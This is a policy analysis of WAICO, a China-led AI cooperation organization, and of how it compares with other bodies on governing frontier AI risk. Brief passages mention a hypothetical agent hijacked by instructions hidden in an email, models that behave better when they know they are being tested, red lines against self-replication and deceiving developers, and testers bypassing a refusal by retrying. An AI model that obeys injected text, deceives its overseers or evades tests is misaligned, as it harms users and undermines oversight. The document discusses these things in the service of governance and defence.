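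This reply is a good argument against a new institution, but it is less convincing about resources, because the UN agencies are short of money and governments often pay more readily for organizations they lead. New Chinese funding for a hospital model in Laos would be useful whichever organization handled it. WAICO therefore supplements the UN only if it brings in help that would not otherwise exist, and so far it has not delivered any help.

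Magliveras even suggests that WAICO could take over part of the UN's role. He argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. If WAICO produced binding rules first, he doubts the UN could ignore them when drafting its own. But WAICO has no clear power to make such rules either. It is more likely to take over the discussion than the lawmaking, especially if the Dialogue lapses after the New York meeting, leaving Shanghai as the only regular place where these governments meet about AI. Whether China works to keep the Dialogue going will therefore be good evidence of whether it really regards the UN as the main channel.

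### A caucus for UN negotiations

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then coordinate positions at the UN. Blablová similarly writes for CEIAS that WAICO may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". On this view, WAICO and the UN complement each other in a way that increases China's influence inside the UN.

If the General Assembly planned to negotiate a resolution on AI standards, WAICO's staff could circulate a draft months ahead, and the Council could adopt it by consensus. Members' diplomats in New York would then present the text together. Many small missions have no AI specialist and would welcome a ready-made position. Other delegations would start from a draft backed by 38 countries, which is much harder to dismiss than one backed by China alone.

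WAICO's signatories make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, which limits what they could achieve as a caucus. If every state voted, they would need 59 votes from other states for a simple majority, or 27 to block a decision that requires two-thirds. They would have more influence in talks that aim for consensus, as the Assembly's negotiations on AI often do, because even a small group can hold up a text.

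China also already has larger caucuses. The Group of Friends has about twice as many participants as WAICO, and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members and often speaks jointly with China. WAICO would add a permanent staff and a formal way of reaching a common position, which an informal group lacks. China probably did not need a treaty for this alone.

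The best argument against Basu's prediction comes from his own account of the Global South. He finds that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing China's views, and that many want human rights safeguards as well as a strong role for the state. He also wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the institutions China was proposing. That has changed, since 38 countries signed within three months, but signing does not make a government vote with China. The signatories include Iran, Brazil, Russia and Georgia. Russia and Georgia fought a war in 2008 and have no diplomatic relations.

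The members have also disagreed about AI before. In December 2024 Russia was one of only two states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, while most of the countries that later signed the WAICO agreement supported it. Military AI is outside WAICO's scope, but the vote shows that Russia was willing to stand almost alone. To get a common position through the Council, China might have to drop whatever divided the members, which could leave a position close to the one the Group of 77 already holds. It would be easy for the members to agree on help for developing countries, but much harder to agree on surveillance or outside inspection of AI companies.

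No joint WAICO position at the UN is on record yet. The New York session in May 2027 will be the first good opportunity for one, if WAICO's Council has met by then.

### The dispute over rights and sovereignty

A caucus would matter most if it changed which principles governments accept, and Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 fears that it will. In his contribution to CEIAS, he writes that China's idea of sovereignty implies digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He argues that in practice this means treating the technology of authoritarian governments as a legitimate alternative to systems that protect rights. WAICO could have this effect without replacing any existing forum, as long as its members promoted China's approach elsewhere.

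Caster also objects to who gets to speak. He says China prefers the multilateral parts of the UN system, where only governments decide, to multistakeholder ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and civil society groups also take part. This matters for rights because the people most likely to complain about a surveillance system are usually outside the government that bought it. WAICO has no known place for nongovernmental groups, whereas the Global Dialogue let them take part.

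The Chinese government answers that digital sovereignty lets each country choose its own path, a position Guo repeated on 26 October. This argument is strong for a government whose hospitals, banks and schools run on software that a foreign supplier could withdraw. Western governments also appeal to sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 of rejecting global governance "for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The European Commission proposed a package of laws on technology sovereignty in June.

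These uses of "sovereignty" overlap only partly. A country can reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies and still let its citizens challenge an AI system in court. Caster is concerned about governments that invoke sovereignty to avoid outside criticism of how they treat their own people. Guo's defence addresses dependence but not this concern.

Signing the WAICO agreement does not release states from their existing human rights obligations. Most signatories are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and assembly, although China has signed it without ratifying it. Caster calls Serbia's signature of the WAICO agreement "a wake-up call" for Europe, but Serbia remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024, less than two years before it signed the WAICO agreement, Georgia signed the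 Council of Europe's AI treaty, which requires governments to protect human rights when they use AI. Whatever their records at home, neither government formally rejected human rights by joining WAICO.

Caster's warning is strongest about what WAICO leaves out. An official who learns about facial recognition on a WAICO course may hear a lot about accuracy and nothing about when the police should need a judge's permission to use it. Critics could test this by reading WAICO's course materials and model rules once it publishes some. A member such as Brazil could insist that the materials and rules cover privacy and the right to appeal against automated decisions, which Brazilian law already protects to some extent. If China refused, Caster's case would be much stronger.

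### How the United States, Europe and Japan have responded

The United States is not known to have made a formal statement about WAICO by name. But the administration's 2025 AI plan called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and Kratsios rejected global governance altogether in his New Delhi speech.

A draft letter that Reuters obtained in August 2026 is the closest thing to a direct response. The State Department addressed it to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June, at a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. American officials planned to tell these countries that they could not also join competing initiatives, according to the Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published as *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote,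 as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026).

*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* noted that in mid-August the letter was still an undated draft that mentioned neither China nor WAICO. The draft set no deadline and did not explain what counts as a conflict or what would happen to a country that ignored the letter. The United States does have leverage, because AI chips need replacing every few years and American export controls affect who can buy them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States.

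Kazakhstan was the only country known to have signed both the American statement and the WAICO agreement. Its AI minister signed the American documents on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony. The United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals for making chips, so pressing the country to choose could backfire. The Kazakh government shows no sign of choosing. On 18 August, soon after news of the letter broke, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI platform for research, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*.

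If the United States sent the letter and enforced it, states would have to give up one group to stay in the other, making WAICO a rival whether or not its members wanted that. Tanner and colleagues report that unnamed experts at a July meeting saw a similar danger that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. The experts also described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer.

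The European Union has stayed closer to the United States but prefers the UN for global rules. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June. In October the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo cited a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur that China had offered the Commission membership of WAICO (*Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, 2026). On 23 October Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had received no formal invitation (EconoTimes, *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*, 2026).

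Both accounts can be true if Chinese diplomats raised the idea informally. It is also unclear what they could have offered, because WAICO membership is open to states and the EU is not one. Observer status would be easier to arrange.

António Costa, president of the European Council, told the General Assembly in September that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). China uses a similar phrase, the "main channel". The EU and China still disagree about what the UN's standards should contain, but both have now publicly committed to negotiating them there. This makes the UN the safest place for a developing country to work on AI rules if it wants to avoid taking sides.

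Japan's government has made no known public statement on WAICO and has instead promoted its own alternative, the Hiroshima Process. Onishi Yohei, a parliamentary vice-minister, represented Japan at the Global Dialogue in July, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI’s attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026). He said there that about 70 countries and regions, including some from the Global South, supported the Hiroshima Process through its Friends Group. He offered cooperation on training people, safety, and AI that reflects each country's language and culture.

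Much of this resembles what China promises through WAICO. Japan also belongs to Pax Silica, which its Foreign Ministry describes as cooperation among "like-minded countries" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Japan therefore works with a select group on supply chains and a much wider one on principles. Developing countries could benefit if China and Japan compete to help them, as long as neither makes them give up the other's offer.

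After the signing in Shanghai, China, the United States, the EU and Japan still agreed on a text about AI, the G20 innovation ministers' statement of 2 September. The Washington Examiner presented it as the start of an American answer to WAICO. The United States held the G20 presidency, and less than seven weeks after founding WAICO, which is meant to coordinate standards, China accepted a text that covered standards and supply chains. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, which have also signed the WAICO agreement, are G20 members too. So is South Africa, but President Trump had announced that it would not be invited to the 2026 summit. China says WAICO will avoid this kind of exclusion.

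The statement is good evidence that governments use several forums at once, and that China doesn't insist on its own. It is weaker evidence of where they will put their effort, because agreeing to a non-binding text commits them to little. China and the United States were also preparing direct talks on AI, outside both WAICO and the G20. WAICO has not recommended anything so far, but if it recommended one way of testing AI systems and the G20 or the OECD recommended another, a regulator in Brasília or Jakarta would face a harder choice.

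## What governing frontier risk requires and which bodies can do it

A shared position at the UN or a new software supplier for a health ministry would not stop a dangerous AI system. To control frontier risk together, governments would need five things:

1. The states that host frontier developers take part.
2. Those states agree which capabilities or behaviours are unacceptable.
3. Someone competent can test models.
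4. Governments report serious incidents to each other.
5. Breaches have consequences.

No international body has all five. WAICO has half of one, because China has signed its agreement and the United States has not.

### Why each requirement matters

A government can order a company on its territory to hand over a model for testing, delay its release or switch it off. Other governments can usually only restrict sales, which achieves little against a model that anyone can download. The United States and China matter most by far, because together they have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If either stays out of an international agreement, the other will hesitate to impose restrictions that its rival's companies escape. The EU has some power over foreign companies because it regulates the models they sell in Europe, but it can't stop a company in San Francisco or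 Hangzhou from training a dangerous model that it never offers there.

The host states also need to agree on what they are trying to prevent, or testers won't know what to look for and governments won't know which results call for action. Limits can cover capabilities, which are what a model can do if somebody tries to make it, and behaviours, which are what it actually does. Governments might agree that no company should release a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, or keep running one that copies itself to outside computers without permission. Limits on behaviour are easier to agree on, since hardly anyone wants a system that escapes its operators. Limits on capability are harder because knowledge that helps someone make a weapon can also help vaccine researchers, and companies will say their safeguards prevent misuse.

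Scientists have shown that agreement between China and the West is possible. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, listed red lines for AI systems, such as replicating themselves, helping with weapons of mass destruction and deceiving their own developers. Governments have not yet adopted such a list.

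Companies test their own models, but they have money at stake in the results. An outside tester needs access to the model before release, computing time and specialists such as virologists. It also needs a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out what someone could do after removing them. Some tests require knowledge that governments keep secret, for instance about nuclear weapons. Even good tests miss things, and some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. But without outside tests, an agreement on unacceptable capabilities would depend on what each company reports about its own models.

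Nuclear power offers the clearest case for reporting incidents. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. AI poses a similar problem because copies of one model run in many countries, so a flaw that one operator discovers is present in all of them. But attackers can learn about a weakness from an AI incident report before anyone has fixed it. A useful system therefore needs a definition of a serious incident, people on duty to receive reports, and rules on who may see them.

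Finally, a developer that delays a profitable model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not, so breaking the rules must carry a penalty. International bodies rarely punish companies themselves, but they can put pressure on the governments that do. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about forty members that sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of those countries, and the listed governments often change their laws to get off the list. An AI body could work similarly if buyers, insurers or chip suppliers took its findings seriously.

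### How WAICO measures up

WAICO's main asset is the membership of China, whose government can make Chinese developers follow a rule. No Western-led group includes a government that can do this. But the WAICO agreement does not oblige China to do so, and China could regulate these companies just as well without the organization. Developers in the United States, Britain, France and South Korea are outside WAICO.

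WAICO has nothing yet for the other four requirements. Its agreement lists addressing AI risk as a purpose but, by Magliveras's account, provides for no agreed limits, testing, incident reports or penalties. China has its own testing institutions, but nothing in the agreement lets WAICO use them.

Magliveras argues that AI needs global rather than national or regional regulation because private companies do most of the development. Global regulation may be needed, but private companies operate under the law of the countries where they have their staff and computers, so their role in development is a reason to involve those countries in particular. For frontier risk, it therefore matters much more which countries join an organization than how many do.

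### What the Western-led groups and the summits have done

The G7's main practical achievement is a reporting framework that the OECD launched in February 2025. Companies that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct fill in a long questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round that spring.

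Companies' answers to the questionnaire let outsiders compare their practices, and a company that publishes a false answer risks its reputation. But participation is voluntary, no Chinese developer took part in the first round, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not define which risks are too great. The answers describe how a company would deal with an incident, but the process does not include a way to alert other governments when one occurs. G7 leaders did not mention the process at their 2026 summit, which suggests that they are unlikely to make it stricter soon.

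The network of AI safety institutes is much stronger on testing. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Farsi. The results, which the network presented in February 2025, showed that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. In a third exercise, in July 2025, the members tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability. They found that details such as how many attempts an agent gets can affect its score.

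These exercises are useful because two governments can't enforce a common limit if a software setting gives them different results from the same model. However, the network was trying to improve its methods, not to decide whether any model was safe enough to release. It dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. The British and American institutes examine some unreleased models, but under voluntary agreements with companies. China does not belong to the network. Members can test Chinese open-weight models once they are public, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's, but by then nobody can recall them.

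The AI summits have brought in more of the right participants. China and the United States both signed the declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this is the strongest commitment on frontier risk from any of these summits.

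Each company, though, sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it. The companies were supposed to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, but nobody penalized those that missed the deadline. Later that year, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. The governments meanwhile moved on to other subjects. The Paris statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign, said little about frontier risk. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, but it was voluntary and mainly about spreading AI's benefits.

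The EU's AI Act has binding consequences. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to Chinese and American companies that offer such models in Europe. It is stronger than anything the G7, the network or the summits have produced, but it governs only one market, and neither the United States nor China had a vote on it.

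### Direct talks between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, began to discuss AI risk directly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They could build on precedents from 2024, when officials from the two countries held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May, and President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

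At the Beijing meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the visit had made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more cautious about what the new channels could achieve. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

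Trump arrived at the September summit wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That was at best a partial account of China's position, because Xi urged safeguards the same day to keep the technology under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

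The governments still agreed at the summit to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's name for AI in general) and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announcement did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In earlier talks, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

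Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. These details matter because a channel is only useful if someone has orders to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

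Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's appeal.

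Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he described it accurately, the agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese summary of the meeting has only a general sentence about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, likewise found few concrete outcomes from the trip.

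The two governments also remain competitors. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called the lead of American companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That belief makes it harder to ask those companies to slow down. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They may yet fill in some of the details there.

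WAICO had no known part in any of this. The published accounts of the three meetings do not mention it, and it covers only civilian AI, which would keep it out of the military understanding anyway. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after 28 other countries signed up to WAICO in Shanghai. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks, two months before the signing, so at most the signing may have made the Americans keener.

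The APEC summit would have been a natural place to promote WAICO, since China was the host, six of the 21 members have signed the agreement, and Xi had used the previous year's summit to appeal for support. This time he called for digital infrastructure and the "broad application" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026). The article doesn't mention WAICO, but short official summaries leave out a lot, so the omission is only weak evidence that he didn't promote it. Still, China so far appears to discuss frontier risk with the United States and development with everybody else, which fits poorly with its objection to a few powerful countries deciding AI's future among themselves.

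### The five bodies compared

The table applies the five requirements to what each body has actually agreed or done.

| Requirement | WAICO | G7 reporting framework | Safety-institute network | AI summits | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host states take part | China, not the United States | United States, not China | United States, not China | Both attend but do not always sign | Both |
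| Agreed limits | None | None | None | Each company sets its own | "Minimum guardrails", undefined |
| Competent testing | None | Companies describe their own tests | Strong on methods, with voluntary access to models | Left to companies and institutes | Plan to compare practices |
| Incident reports | None | Companies describe their procedures | No shared alert system | None | Channel agreed, "incident" undefined |
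| Consequences | None | Publicity | None | Publicity | None announced |

The gaps in the bottom row are the most serious. A group could fill most of the others with technical work, but imposing consequences requires a government to act against its own companies while a rival watches. The network has the testers, but the right governments are in the US–China talks, which don't have the testers.

### Small groups and broad ones

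One could conclude from this comparison that WAICO should serve developing countries' development needs, while a few powerful states deal with frontier risk among themselves. The writer Moisés Naím made the general case for small groups in 2009, arguing that governments should look for the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem.

The two kinds of work differ in ways that support this. A course for Zambian officials is useful even if Cuba sends nobody. Countries asking for help also know best what they need, so a development body benefits from having many of them as members. Frontier safety is closer to what economists call a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines the result. One developer that releases a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others. A frontier safety body therefore needs every state that hosts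 a developer able to release such a model, and at present there are few of them. These states would also have to discuss security flaws and company secrets, which governments are reluctant to do in front of dozens of delegations.

The need for consensus also makes it harder for a broad body to govern frontier risk. If 38 governments must all accept a sentence about dangerous capabilities, the government that objects most will have the most influence over it. WAICO can vote when consensus fails, but a vote by countries without frontier developers would not persuade a country that has them.

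The 1963 nuclear test ban also offers some support. Broad talks in Geneva had stalled by that year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then met in Moscow and, in less than two weeks, finished a treaty banning all but underground tests. Over a hundred states later joined it.

But France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A small group works only if it includes the states that can do the harm. The G7 and the safety-institute network do not include China, so they leave out many of the leading developers. Bessent's own complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks shows why a group of American allies can't manage the problem alone. The argument for a small group therefore supports talks that include both Washington and Beijing much more than it supports the existing Western-led groups.

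Membership would not stay small either. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling, so companies in other countries will eventually be able to build the systems that only a few can build now. A group limited to the current leaders would soon have to admit newcomers or persuade them to accept rules they had no part in writing.

Another objection is fairness. If someone used a frontier model to make a virus or shut down a payment network, people in Kenya or Indonesia could suffer as much as people in California. The Kenyan and Indonesian governments would have had no say in the rules, and under the present US–China arrangement nobody has promised to warn them.

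This objection is a strong argument for giving countries outside the small group a voice, but a vote in WAICO would not necessarily give them one. Brazil could win every vote in the Council without changing anything at an American laboratory. These countries need early warnings, test results they can trust and a chance to comment on proposed limits. A broad body could provide these if it had a working relationship with the states that host the developers.

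The Financial Action Task Force is also a useful model because it shows that a small group can set rules while a broad network reports problems and checks whether countries follow them. Its members, which include China and the United States, write the standards, and nine regional bodies help apply them in most other countries. Governments outside the core group have complained for years that they have too little influence over rules that can cut them off from foreign banks.

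The most practical way to divide the work on AI would be for the United States and China to negotiate limits, with the other main host states joining early, while a broader body handles warnings and consultation. The UN has a better claim than WAICO to be that body because every state already belongs to it, but WAICO could help if it did some of the work sooner.

### What WAICO could add without new powers

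Four kinds of safety work would fit the functions WAICO already has. None would need an amendment or bind any member, though all would have to wait until the organization has a working Council and staff.

The simplest step is a shared system for incident reports. Suppose a bank in Jakarta found that an AI agent had transferred money after reading instructions hidden in an email. Indonesia's regulator could send WAICO a short form with the model and version, a description of what happened, and whether engineers had reproduced it. WAICO's staff would warn the developer, allow a few days for a fix, and then alert the other members. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for decades. The OECD published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, and if WAICO used it too, the two sets of reports would be easy to combine.

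Such a system would help mainly with flaws in models that many countries use. It would be less likely to catch a dangerous model inside a laboratory, because the developer might be the only one who knew about it. The system's credibility would depend on how it treated Chinese companies. Other governments would have a reason to take WAICO seriously if it promptly circulated a member's report of a serious flaw in a popular Chinese model.

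WAICO could also work on common test methods. The safety institutes' exercises showed that safeguards can weaken outside English, and people in WAICO's signatory countries speak many languages that developers rarely test. Members could write prompts in Lao, Amharic or Kazakh, agree on how to score the answers, and publish the settings so that others could repeat the tests. Kenya belongs to the safety-institute network and has signed the WAICO agreement, so it could help keep the two sets of methods compatible. WAICO should leave tests of whether models help with making biological weapons to institutions that can keep the questions secret, because publishing them could be dangerous.

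A safety working group, which the Council could create as a subsidiary body, could organize both projects. Magliveras notes that members of the Universal Postal Union fund separate bodies, called cooperatives, in exchange for particular services. The members that wanted a WAICO safety group could fund it in the same way, which would spare the poorest signatories the cost.

The group could start with a dozen specialists who publish their disagreements as well as their conclusions. One of its first tasks could be to draft a list of unacceptable behaviours, beginning with the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing. The list would bind nobody, but it would raise a question that the Chinese government has so far avoided, which is whether it would stop a Chinese company from crossing one of those lines.

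Observer seats would give WAICO some contact with the hosts that are not members. The United States is unlikely to take one soon, given Kratsios's hostility to anything resembling global governance. Singapore is a better first candidate because it has led joint tests in the safety-institute network, belongs to GPAI and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Britain or the EU might follow if the working group produced something their own testers could use. Western governments may worry that attending would lend prestige to a Chinese project, but they could limit an observer's role to technical meetings and withdraw easily.

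## A test case: a dangerous open-weight model from a member state

In this hypothetical case, a Chinese company offers a new model through its paid service and has promised to publish the weights, the model's trained parameters, in twelve days. Its engineers then run a last round of tests with the safeguards switched off. The model breaks into copies of a hospital network and an electricity company's control system and takes full control of both with almost no human help. No earlier downloadable model could do this. In this scenario, WAICO's agreement is in force, so China is a full member, and the organization has only the powers described earlier.

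The twelve days are based on a real release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Why publication cannot be undone

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. While a company keeps those files on its own computers, it can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards or switch the model off. Once it publishes the files, anyone can copy them and run the model on private machines, where the company can do none of these things. Those copies would still work even if the company deleted its own.

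Safeguards inside the model offer little protection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got past the refusal without reversing the training, by trying again a few times.

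Cost is a better barrier, at least for now. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026) reports a similar argument from an engineer at Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. The engineer argued that publishing weights hardly affects China's security, because few people can run the models on a threatening scale and the United States, which can, already has stronger ones.

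But attackers can rent computers. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices, against about $85 with the American models used for comparison.

### How close real models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and puts it 93 days behind publicly available closed models. That is the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared.

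Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. UK AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, would help develop code that exploits security flaws. It also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. It refused none of the offensive hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates,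 at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

None of these models has shown the abilities of the hypothetical one. In UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps, although nobody was defending the network. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

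However, closed models made one of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. If open models stay six or seven months behind, an open model with similar ability should arrive around the end of the year. That date is a rough guess, because UK AISI warns that its measurements can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

Z.ai has already faced a milder version of the decision in this case. In August it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. The company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and it published the weights despite acknowledging that it could not control how people used them after release.

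### What China can do at home

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government has the means, legal or otherwise, to stop the release, and infers that officials did not regard earlier models as an unacceptable risk. It is less clear that any existing rule would require officials to act.

| Instrument | Status | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Many public services in China need a security assessment, mainly of content; the measures were not designed for downloads |
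| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Binding | Commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but sets no test for a model to pass |
| Vulnerability rules (2021) | Binding | Limit whom the company may tell about unpublished flaws |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding | The company registers before licensing listed AI technology abroad |
| Additions to the export control list (October 2026) | Published as a draft | Would ban or restrict some hacking technology but make open releases easy |
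| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Describes risks and recommends precautions |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Offers red lines that a laboratory can adopt |
| DeepSeek's risk policy (December 2026) | Company policy | Would hold back the weights if DeepSeek had built the model |

Export controls are the binding rules most relevant to this problem. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. According to Xinhua, the ban would cover AI technology for generating malicious code, and the restrictions would cover AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. Since that day, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

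Officials seem to apply this process to open-weight releases. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). But registration mainly covers the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and its value, none of which would reveal bad test results.

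The draft would also grant licences almost automatically to companies that open-source AI technology, and it would exempt technology that is already public. Officials could therefore use the controls only before a model is published. Much would depend on whether they treated a general-purpose model that can write malicious code as a banned technology or as an ordinary model with one worrying skill.

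The proposal also mentions WAICO, but only as a reason to export more. Xinhua reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson promised extra "convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for building capacity, sharing technology and making rules together. The spokesperson did not say whether this would cover models with dangerous abilities.

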